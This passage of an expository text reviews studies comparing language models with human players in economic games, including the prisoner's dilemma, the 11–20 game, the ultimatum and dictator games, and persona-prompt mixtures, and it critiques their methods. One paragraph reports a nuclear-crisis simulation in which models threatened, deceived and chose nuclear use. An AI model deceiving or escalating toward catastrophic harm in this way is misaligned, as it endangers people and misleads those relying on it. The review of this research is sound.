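At λ = 0.1, the player mostly switches from the popular action A to the better action B, which people also choose fairly often. It rarely plays C, although C's payoff is slightly higher, because people almost never choose it. In Diplomacy the payoffs depend on what the other six players do, so piKL applies the same rule to them, which keeps its forecasts of their moves close to human habits.

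In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that this search predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. In chess and Go, a similar search improved the predictions. A likely reason is that people look ahead, and search restores some of the calculation the clone failed to learn.

Later work applied the same penalty during self-play training to let an agent improve without drifting from human conventions. It also let λ vary between players, so the other players are a mixture of types that follow the human clone more or less closely. Such an agent combines human players and a solver, and λ sets how much each contributes.

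### From game records to web text

The chess results show that next-token training alone can teach a network to infer a hidden trait of the player and use it to choose moves, but they don't establish that a model trained on web text does this for traits such as generosity or depth of reasoning.

One difference is the amount of evidence. An earlier model trained on about 130,000 human games of Othello had performed poorly, and Karvonen used 16 million games because he suspected that was too few. The web contains nothing close to 16 million complete records of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and most text about such games comes from people reporting or explaining play, not from the players.

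Skill also differs from most of the traits that matter in social games. It runs along one scale, and nearly every chess move provides some evidence about it. A cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma fits several types of player, and further rounds of cooperation may not show which one is playing.

A low temperature can improve play in chess, but it doesn't improve play in a social game in the same way. Chess players make different mistakes, while good players tend to agree on the best move, so the most common move is often a good one. In the dictator game there is no correct amount to give. If 40 percent of people give nothing, 35 percent give half and the rest choose amounts in between, a clone at temperature zero always gives nothing, so it no longer imitates the people who give, even though their choices weren't mistakes.

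## Default play compared with human subjects and experts

In chess, researchers can compare a clone with the players it learned from. In bargaining games and social dilemmas, they can only compare general models, whose training text nobody has sorted by type of player, with human subjects from similar experiments. The simplest comparison uses default play, which is how a model plays when given only the rules, with no persona or description of the opponent. The models below are post-trained assistants, so their default play reflects that later training as well as the human text.

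### First impressions

The best-known early claim that chatbots play like people came from Mei, Xie and colleagues in 2024. They had ChatGPT play several economic games and compared its choices with those of tens of thousands of people. In each trial they drew one choice by the chatbot and one by a random person, and checked which was more common among people. In most games, GPT-4's choice was the more common one at least as often as the person's.

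A test of this kind favors typical choices. Suppose that 40 percent of dictators give nothing, 35 percent give half and 25 percent give a fifth. A machine that always gives nothing ties with a random person 40 percent of the time and wins the other 60 percent, because its choice is the most common one. It never loses, while a real person drawn from the same population loses about a third of the time. The machine is therefore rated more human than a real person, even though its choice never varies.

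According to the summary in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4's choices varied little from run to run, like those of one person answering the same question many times. GPT-4 also avoided the selfish extremes that many people choose, such as giving nothing, and cooperated more than the median person in the prisoner's dilemma.

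Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in repeated games. GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it never forgave an opponent who had defected once. This is the grim strategy, which many laboratory subjects also play. In a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, GPT-4 failed to take turns, which is a simple solution and an obvious human convention.

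### Cooperation in 121 games

Cera Palatsi and colleagues used a much larger set of games. Their human data come from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. In each single-round game, two players simultaneously chose to cooperate or defect, with neutral labels for the two options. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection 5. A lone cooperator earned from 0 to 10 points and a lone defector from 5 to 15, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 games. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

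The researchers who ran the human experiment had already sorted the visitors into types, each with a simple rule.

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates if |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector |
| Pessimist | 21% | a lone cooperator earns more than 5 |
| Optimist | 20% | a lone defector earns less than 10 |
| Trustful | 17% | always |
| Undefined | 12% | at random |

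Under these rules, only the trustful players and half of the undefined ones cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, 23 percent in total. In the games where every rule favors cooperation, 94 percent of players cooperate.

Three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B (Meta), Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) and Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba), played each game 20 times at temperature 0.8. The table compares their cooperation rates with those of people and with the Nash equilibrium. The squared gap is the squared difference between two cooperation rates, averaged over the 121 games.

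| Player | Average cooperation | Squared gap from people | Correlation with people | Squared gap from Nash | Correlation with Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – | 0.096 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.096 | 0.78 | – | – |

Game by game, Llama's cooperation rates are clearly the closest to people's. They typically differ by about 18 percentage points (the square root of 0.031), compared with 31 for the Nash equilibrium. Some of the 18 points is noise, because a rate based on 20 runs can easily be off by 10 points. In average cooperation across all the games, the equilibrium is closest to people, and Llama is barely closer than Qwen.

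Llama and Qwen do differ, but less than the labels "human" and "rational" suggest. Qwen's play has a correlation of 0.79 with people's, about the same as the Nash equilibrium's correlation with people's play. The label "Nash" also needs qualifying, because some of the games have more than one equilibrium. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose between them by simulating a population that starts with half its members cooperating and moves towards whichever choice earns more.

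A bigger problem is that the researchers had to change their method several times to get a match with people. When they gave Llama the rules and asked for a one-word answer, its cooperation looked almost random. They then rewrote the instructions, partly because the models kept playing to beat the other player instead of to earn points. They also asked for long answers, added a guide to comparing the payoffs, and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic or arithmetic. The human pattern became clear only after those answers were removed.

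The researchers also chose the versions of the guide and the filter that produced the most cooperation in games where they considered cooperation the only sensible choice. People cooperate often in those games too, so the match there is partly a result of the tuning. The low cooperation in games with a high temptation to defect is better evidence of a match because the tuning did not target it. However, the researchers filtered the model's answers for bad arithmetic and did not do the same for the festival visitors.

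We also cannot conclude from the match that Llama contains the five types, because each run played one game in isolation, while the types describe how one person plays across many games. A single player who randomizes could produce the same cooperation rates, as Kuhn's theorem suggests. An experimenter could test for the types by having each run play a dozen games and then sorting the runs with the method used for the visitors.

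Cera Palatsi and colleagues also had Llama play 320 games that no one had played in the original experiment, and preregistered a design for comparing its choices with people's. The results would be stronger evidence than the original match, because the researchers could not have tuned their prompts to fit those results.

### The 11–20 game

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, compared the whole spread of models' requests in the 11–20 game with that of Arad and Rubinstein's students. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that stays finite when a model never makes some human choice. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and M the average of the two, it is

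½ Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/M(x)]

The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a model's request were always 17, close to the students' average of 17.1, its score would be about 0.47, compared with about 0.73 if the request were always 19.

In early 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and four Llama models. Every model's distribution of requests differed from that of the 108 students far more than chance would explain. Most models' requests were usually 19 or 20, while the students' most common request was 17. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose requests were more widely spread than the students'. The results were about the same at temperatures 0.5 and 1.

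Changing the rules widened the gap between models and people. In the cycle version, many more of the students asked for 19, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered as they had before. GPT-3.5 shifted towards 12, which few people would choose.

The models' explanations give reason to doubt that requests of 19 and 20 reflect shallow human reasoning, at levels 1 and 0. Both Claude models sometimes claimed that the bonus went to whoever asked for one shekel more than the other player, which would make 20 the best response to 19. Claude 3 Opus also defended high requests as fair because they let the opponent earn more. These explanations may not be the real causes of the choices, but they show that a model can request 20 for several reasons other than the naive play assumed in the level-k model.

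The researchers then tried nearly everything that might bring the models closer to people. Telling a model to reason step by step or to take a deep breath did not help in most cases. Switching between English, Chinese, Spanish and German changed the answers, though the rules were the same. When the prompt contained three worked examples, the models mostly copied the numbers in them. Even Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, did not reproduce the students' choices. (Prompts that mix several kinds of player are another approach, which needs its own discussion.)

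Only one of Gao and colleagues' methods, training GPT-4o (a later model) on the students' published choices and reasons, produced a distribution they could not statistically distinguish from the students'. This shows that the model could learn the distribution, but not that ordinary pretraining had taught it how students play or that the trained model would do well in a new game.

### How recall could imitate a match

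A model given the results of an experiment can reproduce them without thinking like the subjects. Gao and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's article, which includes the students' percentages. The models' choices then became more like the students', though still measurably different. If the models had memorized the article instead of receiving it in the prompt, an experimenter could have mistaken this similarity for human-like reasoning.

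The models may well have memorized articles about better-known games. When asked 100 times to reproduce the instructions of the guessing game, they succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of attempts, but they almost never succeeded for the 11–20 game. They also played the 11–20 game badly, whereas earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the guessing game.

Two games are too few to prove that recall caused the difference. Whether a model can recite an experiment's instructions also does not show whether the experiment's results influence its play. Cera Palatsi and colleagues avoided words such as "cooperate" and "opponent" because they noticed that these words triggered memorized game theory. This reduces the risk of recall, but the payoffs alone can still identify a famous game.

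A model can also look more rational than it is because it recalls the textbook solution, or more human than it is because it recalls the average result from human subjects. A good test uses a new variant of the game for which human data exist but are not yet published.

### Dividing money

In the ultimatum game, people offer a little more than 40 percent on average, and the most common offer is half. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, looked for two patterns in how six models play. In what they call Spock mode, after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model keeps as much as it can as proposer and accepts almost anything as responder. In human mode, it offers a fair share and rejects low offers. They found both patterns, along with an unexpected altruistic mode in which a model gives away much more than half.

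The amounts ranged from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination 50 times. The table gives the average offer and, from a separate experiment, the smallest share a responder should accept according to each model.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
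| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Llama 3.3's average offer of 44 percent is the closest to what people offer, but only because very different offers cancel out. With $10 at stake, Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates that the model offers another AI about 92 percent when playing for itself and about 20 percent when advising a person. No human population is known to do anything like this.

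Most of the models hardly varied within a single combination, so Araujo and Uhlig cut the planned 100 runs of each to 50. Repeating one prompt therefore does not produce a varied group of proposers. The answers vary when the prompt changes, which could mean that the model infers a different kind of player from each description or that it plays as one player who responds strongly to wording. The modes are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a mixture of players.

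Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the altruistic mode comes from training that rewards helpfulness and politeness, but they could not check this because they did not test any base models. The models' explanations mostly cite the risk of rejection. Mistral once advised keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance more likely. A player who gives 90 percent because it badly overestimates that risk is not being altruistic. Some explanations also called the game zero-sum or recommended tit-for-tat, even though the game has only one round.

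Araujo and Uhlig also considered a parrot mode, in which models copy the results of published experiments. They concluded from the models' explanations that it plays little or no role. This evidence is weak, since they warn elsewhere that the explanations do not reliably show how a model chose its offer.

People usually offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, because the other player can refuse. A model might make a normal offer in each game and still reverse this pattern, so comparing the two games tells us more than either alone. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten models play both games at five stakes and two levels of prior wealth, repeating each condition 150 times. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1,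 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five offered more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse.

DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the selfish player described in textbooks. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. In its written reasoning, it considered how little it could offer without being refused.

Polachek and colleagues compared ten models with people in an earlier experiment in northeast India, which had 916 participants and stakes of up to 1,600 hours' wages. As the stakes rose, people offered a smaller share. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell steadily, and it offered much less than people at every stake. Four models offered more than people at all stakes, two offered less, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The instructions in India were designed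 to encourage low offers, so a model that offered more than these villagers may not be more generous than people in general. Prior wealth did not significantly affect the villagers' offers, but it lowered those of most models.

Ordinary chatbots may be more consistent. Gu's *Is AI Becoming More Human?* repeats Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30 and 47 percent, with none of the extreme modes. These offers are within the human range, but they vary less than people's, which include many equal splits and some very low offers. Such a narrow range near the human average could also come from one moderately generous character.

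### Predicting people who are too rational

Models learn from text that contains far more descriptions of decisions than records of them, and people describe others' decisions as more sensible than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found signs that models share this error. The study used individual choices between gambles rather than games, so there was no opponent to predict.

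A typical problem offers a choice between $4 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $10. A gamble's expected value is the sum of each payoff times its probability, so the second option has an expected value of $5. The human data cover 9,831 such problems, with at least 15 people answering each one. Liu and colleagues had models predict one person's choice, predict the share of people choosing each option, or make the choice themselves.

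People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the option of higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step and predicted what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94. When it took the subject's place and made the choices itself, the correlation was 0.90. The model therefore overestimated how closely people follow expected value, and its own choices also followed it more closely than people's did.

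Without written reasoning, the models were less rational, but not much more like people. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions correlated with expected value at only 0.41 in this condition. A statistical model of its answers suggested that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes weighed probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them. People also misjudge probabilities, but they ignore them less often.

Whether written reasoning improved GPT-4-Turbo's predictions depends on the measure. Reasoning raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices from 0.58 to 0.63, but also raised the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. When the models reasoned, they gave the same answer every time, so the predicted share was always 0 or 100 percent. If 60 percent of people choose an option, a prediction of 100 percent correctly identifies the majority's choice but has a squared error of 0.16.

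In a second task, the models inferred what a person liked from what that person had chosen. People who do this tend to assume that the chooser was rational, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match how people expect each other to behave rather than how they actually behave. They suggest that editing may contribute, because it removes mistakes from books and articles before models are trained on them.

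The model may be imitating an observer who explains what a sensible person would do, a role that level-k types do not cover. That would also explain why early chatbots seemed human to people, since readers judge a move by what they expect a sensible person to do. But the evidence comes from gambles, and the model might produce different text in a game.

### Playing better than people

The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random a third of the time. A player can do better against a predictable opponent, but only by noticing the pattern. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models in games of 300 rounds against 15 simple programs. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. Each model played every program 20 times,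 making 90,000 moves per model.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the programs with fixed patterns. They found the patterns sooner, but people eventually won about as often. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the games went on. None of the players could exploit the most complex of these programs.

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises short computer programs. Each program predicted a player's next move from the game so far. The search favored programs that were simple enough to read and predicted well on games they had not been fitted to. The researchers then chose the simplest program that scored nearly as well as the best one.

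The programs for people and for the three stronger models each have two parts. One tracks which moves have worked in which situations, and the other predicts the opponent's next move. They differ in how they predict. The program for people counts only how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the Gemini models count which move follows which, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps a still more detailed record. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, counting single moves is useless because each is played a third of the time, but counting which move follows which reveals that paper always follows rock.

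The program written for people predicted human moves better than the models' programs did, but it predicted each model's moves less well than that model's own program. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as proof of what happens inside a person or a network. The human program describes an average player, and an expert might keep a more detailed record too. The researchers disclose that they were all employed by Google, which makes Gemini.

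The results of the three stronger models look most like the solver's, though none of the simple answers about whom a model imitates fits them. The models won more often than an equilibrium player, who would win a third of the time against any opponent. They also beat the average human subject.

An earlier study of a ten-round version found that GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and that GPT-4 played worse than people. Within a few years, models therefore went from winning less often than people to winning more often. Along the way, a model would have matched the human average by coincidence, and it would have looked human-like in a study that measured only winning rates.

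### Security experts and simulated crises

Students and festival visitors are a weak standard for government decisions, so some researchers have compared models with experts instead. In 2024, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared 214 national-security experts with simulated teams of language-model players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups' responses were broadly similar, but individual actions differed, and the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions.

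The discussions the models wrote for the simulated players were also unrealistically harmonious, without the disagreement of real teams. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. If the models were imitating a mixture of strategists, such extreme descriptions should have had an effect, so this result is evidence against that idea, at least for those models and that scenario.

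Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other. The models threatened, deceived and reasoned about what the other side believed. They were willing to use nuclear weapons, and none ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing.

Payne's models played only each other, so the study cannot show how experts would have played the same crisis. Real leaders have behaved very differently, as no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But most of the nuclear exchanges in a model's training data take place in thrillers, war games and works of strategy, where writers have less to write about if a crisis ends quietly. The models may have continued that kind of text. They may equally have pursued victory because it seemed to be the aim of the game, as human players sometimes do. Giving experts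 and models the same scenario, once as a government exercise and once as a chapter of a novel, would help to separate these explanations.

### Similar training text, different players

Llama, Qwen and Mistral learned from huge collections of web text that probably overlap heavily. If two models learned perfectly from the same text, they would give the same probabilities after the same prompt, because only one set of probabilities minimizes the training loss. So the differences in their play must come from something other than the text they share.

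One possible reason models play differently is that their developers filter and repeat training documents differently. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data may have included more game theory. Even a modest difference in the data could have a large effect on play, especially at low temperatures.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues also suggest that Qwen may reason better about payoffs. A model that can't follow the payoffs will not play like a game theorist, however much game theory its training data contained. Qwen's cooperation was not random even when it gave one-word answers, and a clear pattern appeared once it could write long ones. Mistral showed a pattern only after it was given the guide.

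The third source is post-training, which differs between developers and can differ between models from the same developer. The two Llama models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment offered 68 and 44 percent on average, although they also differ greatly in size. None of these comparisons can separate the three sources, because the models differ in all three at once. Comparing two models with the same pretraining, only one of which has post-training, comes closer to separating them.

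Models trained on similar text can still differ in how much they memorize and in which prompts elicit it. The differences between models therefore do not show an absence of recall, although Cera Palatsi and colleagues take them as evidence against it on the grounds that models trained on similar text should have memorized similar things. The differences do rule out the simpler idea that web text contains one typical human player whom any model trained on it will imitate.

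Newer models also don't seem to be converging on one style of play. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 offered more when the other player could refuse, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released after Opus 4.1, offered less. Their developers released all three models in 2025 and have since replaced them.

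## Prompts that name a type of player

A model's default play may reflect only part of what it has learned about people. Given only the rules of the 11–20 game, GPT-4o asks for 19 in 87 percent of runs. If it has also learned how level-2 and level-3 players reason, an instruction to play as one might lead it to use that knowledge. Manning and Horton (2025) tested this in *General Social Agents* by writing descriptions of players and searching for the combination that best reproduced human choices.

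### Fitting a mixture of instructions

Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions that each tell GPT-4o it is a human with the usual biases and then describe how it plays. Eight of them describe levels of reasoning, such as varying between levels 1 and 2, and briefly explain level-k thinking. GPT-4o played the game 100 times under each instruction at temperature 1, writing down its thoughts before choosing a number.

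The researchers then gave each instruction θ a weight w(θ). Let F(x) be the share of students who asked for x or less, and F_θ(x) the same share for the model under instruction θ. The best weights minimize

Σ_x | F(x) − Σ_θ w(θ) F_θ(x) |

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. The human data were the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students in the basic version.

| Instruction | Weight |
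|---|---|
| Varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 47% |
| Varies between levels 0 to 5 | 34% |
| Picks randomly among the lower numbers, believing that this is the best way to win | 11% |
| Level 0, takes the most guaranteed money | 7% |
| Varies between levels 0 to 4 | 1% |
| Five others, including "You are Homo Economicus" | 0% |

With these weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the students' choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3. This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had ten weights to adjust and the game has only ten possible requests. Keeping the weights fixed and changing the rules was a better test. In the cycle version, the divergence was 0.28, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o without instructions. In the costless version, it was 0.15, compared with 0.93.

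### Julius Caesar, personality types and fixed numbers

Manning and Horton repeated the procedure with three sets of instructions that have no plausible connection to strategic reasoning. One set named 20 historical figures, and another named the 16 Myers-Briggs types, a popular but scientifically dubious personality classification. The third set told the model to always pick a certain number from 11 to 20.

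The historical figures and personality types fit even the basic game poorly. The best mixture of historical figures was 89 percent Julius Caesar and 11 percent Confucius, with a divergence of 2.16. The best mixture of personality types was a single type, with a divergence of 2.36. If Caesar, Einstein and Mother Teresa nearly always ask for 19, no mixture of them will have 32 percent of players asking for 17, as the students did.

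The fixed numbers fitted the basic game perfectly because each weight could be set to match the students' percentage for that number. But the weights stay the same when the rules change, so the mixture still predicts that 12 percent of players will ask for 19 in the cycle version, where 47 percent of the students did.

Historical names and personality types hardly affected GPT-4o's choices in Manning and Horton's experiment. Manning and Horton conclude that these labels failed because they do not cause people's choices in these games, but their experiment can't establish this, since nobody gave the students a personality test and nobody knows how Caesar would have played. "Always pick 17" completely determines the move, but it describes a player who ignores the rules. To predict play in a new game, a description has to change the model's moves and let them vary with the payoffs. A level of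 reasoning does both, because it describes a calculation that the player can repeat with new numbers.

### Games that nobody had played

GPT-4o's training data may describe Arad and Rubinstein's variants, so Manning and Horton designed four new games. Three resemble the original versions but use the numbers 1 to 10 and a smaller bonus, and the fourth uses the numbers 1 to 7. The researchers preregistered the design and ran the model before collecting choices from 955 people recruited online.

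The fitted mixture reduced the divergence from people's choices by 53 to 73 percent, compared with GPT-4o without instructions. In the basic and cycle versions, it also predicted the new online players' choices better than the original students' choices did. In the basic version, the online players most often chose 8, while the students' results would suggest 7. Each of the three other sets of instructions did no better than GPT-4o without instructions in at least two of the four games.

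A much larger experiment varied the range of numbers, the guaranteed points, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it to produce 883,320 different games. In one game, each player chooses a number from 7 to 22 and receives that many points plus one. Both get 2 more points if their numbers differ by more than 4. The best choice is 22, whatever the other player does. Other games reward players for choosing the same number or numbers with an even sum.

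Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, or about three people per game. Because the games are a random sample, the average result applies to all 883,320 games, although three people are too few to show much about any single game.

The researchers measured how much probability each method gave to the moves people made. To keep a single unexpected move from ruling out a method, they treated a fifth of all choices as random, replacing each method's probability P for a move with 0.8 × P + 0.2/K, where K is the number of possible moves.

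On average, the fitted mixture gave people's moves 3.41 times the probability that GPT-4o gave them without instructions, and 2.44 times their probability under the Nash equilibrium. (Many games have several equilibria, so the researchers used a standard procedure to select one.) The mixture predicted people's moves better than the uninstructed model in 72 percent of games, and better than the equilibrium in 62 percent. It still did better than both on average when the researchers assumed that 5, 10 or 30 percent of choices were random.

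The same experiment also compared the fitted mixture with random guessing, which gives every number the same probability. The mixture gave people's moves only 1.81 times the probability that random guessing did. It follows that GPT-4o without instructions gave those moves only about half the probability that random guessing did, and the equilibrium gave them about three quarters. Much of the mixture's advantage over these two may therefore come from spreading its predictions more widely.

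The scoring method heavily penalizes narrow predictions. Suppose a game has ten possible moves and a method always predicts one of them. After the adjustment, that move has a probability of 82 percent and every other move has 2 percent, while random guessing gives each move 10 percent. The method would have to be right about 43 percent of the time to match random guessing. In most games, people's choices varied too much for that. People chose even the fitted mixture's most probable move only 24 percent of the time. That was still well above chance in games with 5 to 21 options, so the mixture did more than spread probability across many moves.

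(Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes the software used for the simulations.)

### Motives as instructions

Levels of reasoning are of little use in the dictator game because the player has no opponent to outguess, so researchers have instead written prompts that describe what the player wants. According to Manning and Horton, Horton suggested an early version of selecting prompts to match human data in a 2023 paper on simulated economic agents. That paper also explored how a language model plays allocation games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin designed to study social preferences.

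Manning and Horton returned to these games with a prompt that rates the player from 1 to 10 on efficiency (concern for the total payoff), self-interest and dislike of inequality. They searched for three sets of ratings that together matched people's choices in six dictator games. The average gap between the model's and people's rates of choosing an option fell from 42 to 20 percentage points. In 20 two-stage games they had not used for fitting, the gap fell from 52 to 17 points for the first player and from 29 to 15 for the second.

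As a check, the researchers replaced the motives with ratings for swimming ability, passion for taxidermy and enjoyment of the television comedy *New Girl*. No combination of these ratings matched people's choices better than GPT-4o without instructions.

The motives helped much less in eight new three-player games, where the gap fell only from 26 to 21 points. The fitted ratings are also hard to interpret as descriptions of people, because one of the three simulated players has the maximum rating for both self-interest and dislike of inequality, which conflict whenever an equal split costs the player money.

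In *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations* (2025), Xie, Mei and colleagues had GPT-4o itself write the instructions. The instructions covered seven roles in five games, including the dictator, both players in the ultimatum game, and the investor and banker in a trust game, where the investor sends money that is tripled and the banker decides how much to return. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 comparison of ChatGPT with human players.

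For each possible move, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe a player who would make it, without mentioning the game or the move. They tested each description ten times. If the most common choice differed from the target move, GPT-4o could revise the description up to three times. This produced 10,696 descriptions. One written for a dictator who gives nothing begins "You are a purely self-interested player", and others describe people who value fairness or generosity.

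With its usual prompt, GPT-4o covered only a narrow range of human choices, but the descriptions produced the full range. Xie and colleagues then weighted the descriptions to match the choices of 68,779 people, mostly students, who had played on a classroom platform. They measured the match with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far choices must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For dictators dividing $100, the distance fell from about $26 to $0.74, compared with $0.69 for a random sample of 1,000 of the human players. After the choices were rounded, a statistical test could not distinguish the fitted mixtures from people in five of the seven roles.

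The weights transferred poorly from one role to another. The table shows the distance from people's choices when the weights come from different roles. Every player divides or returns part of a fixed sum.

| Weights fitted to | Dictator | Ultimatum proposer | Banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting (usual prompt) | 25.6 | 12.0 | 20.4 |
| Dictator | 0.7 | 17.9 | 4.1 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 22.4 | 0.9 | 19.9 |
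| Banker | 5.7 | 17.6 | 1.5 |

The dictator and banker mixtures work fairly well in each other's role, perhaps because both players decide alone how much to give. Neither works for the proposer, whose offer the other player can refuse. If the descriptions captured stable motives, a selfish player should give nothing as a dictator but offer enough as a proposer to avoid rejection. GPT-4o may fail to make that adjustment, or it may treat the descriptions mostly as instructions about how much to give. Across all seven roles, weights from another role beat the usual prompt in 36 of 42 cases, but most of these matches were far worse than in the role used for fitting.

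Xie and colleagues also treat the weights as evidence of why people chose as they did. In dictator games, the mixture fitted to students put more weight on selfish descriptions than the mixture fitted to other adults. But the amounts given would produce this difference by themselves. GPT-4o wrote selfish descriptions for small gifts, so the mixture for any population that gives little will weight them heavily, whatever its members' motives. A student who kept the money because she needed it for rent would count as selfish. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not link motives to moves as people do. The descriptions had similar effects on Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that the link is not peculiar to GPT-4o, but both models could be wrong about people in the same way.

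### Identities without instructions on how to play

A prompt that names a level of reasoning or a motive specifies much of how to play. A prompt such as "You are a 45-year-old married woman with a degree" leaves the model to work out what such a person would do, which is closer to the ability the mixture view predicts. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma gave ten models random identities of this kind, including age, sex, education, income, occupation and a Myers-Briggs type. Each model played 10,000 dictator games. The recipient was sometimes a friend or a stranger whom the player would later meet, and some versions let the player take money.

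Ma compared the direction of each factor's effect with the direction found in earlier human studies. GPT-4o matched them on 2 of 14 factors, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the open models, on 10. The highest possible score was 12, because the human research had no agreed direction for temperature or household income. Ma counted a match only if the effect was large enough to distinguish from chance, and a match does not show that the effect was as large as in people.

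The two models differed most in how they responded to personal characteristics. Llama 3.1 405B responded in the expected direction to education, sex, marital status and all four Myers-Briggs dimensions. None of the personal characteristics had a statistically clear effect on GPT-4o's gifts. Both of GPT-4o's matches concern the situation. It gave more to a stranger it would meet later, and less when it could also take money.

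This casts doubt on generalizing from the failure of personality types in the 11–20 game, because Manning and Horton tested only GPT-4o. The games also differ, so a personality type that suggests warmth might affect a gift without affecting a strategic request. Until someone repeats the 11–20 experiment with other models, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to GPT-4o.

Even with varied identities, most of the models gave either nothing or exactly half in a large share of games, and few gifts fell in between. In the human studies that Ma cites, 36 percent of people gave nothing, 17 percent gave half, 5 percent gave everything, and more than 40 percent gave some other amount.

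Asking the models to predict what a person with a given identity would do, rather than to be that person, made little difference. GPT-4o then matched 4 of the 14 factors, and Llama 3.1 405B again matched 10. So the instruction to role-play doesn't seem to be the main reason GPT-4o responds weakly to identity. Ma suggests that efforts to remove stereotypes from models may explain some of the mismatch with people. If so, post-training might have weakened associations that the base model had learned.

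### The same persona in different models

If a persona determined how a model behaves, the same persona should produce similar behavior in any model that can enact it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested this on a simulated social network. They took personas from Moltbook, a real network where AI agents post messages. Each persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. They rotated the personas among five open models, so that different models played the same persona.

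They then measured how many comments each agent's posts received and how much of the variation they could attribute to the persona or to the underlying model.

| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

For four models, knowing the persona did not improve predictions of results that the researchers had held back from the analysis. A classifier could identify the model from an agent's choice of words with 92 percent accuracy, but the persona with only 33 percent. The personas did affect the writing, since 33 percent is about 14 times better than chance.

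These percentages do not apply directly to games, because comments measure how other agents react to a post, not how its author chooses between cooperation and defection. The personas also came from AI agents, whose biographies may differ less than those of a selfish trader and a generous nurse. The four-model result comes from 24 simulations. Still, researchers could use the same rotation in a dictator game by giving each persona to several models and comparing the variation between personas with the variation between models. An experimenter who tests ten personas in only one model can mistake that model's tendencies for the characters' behavior.

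### What the fitted weights measure

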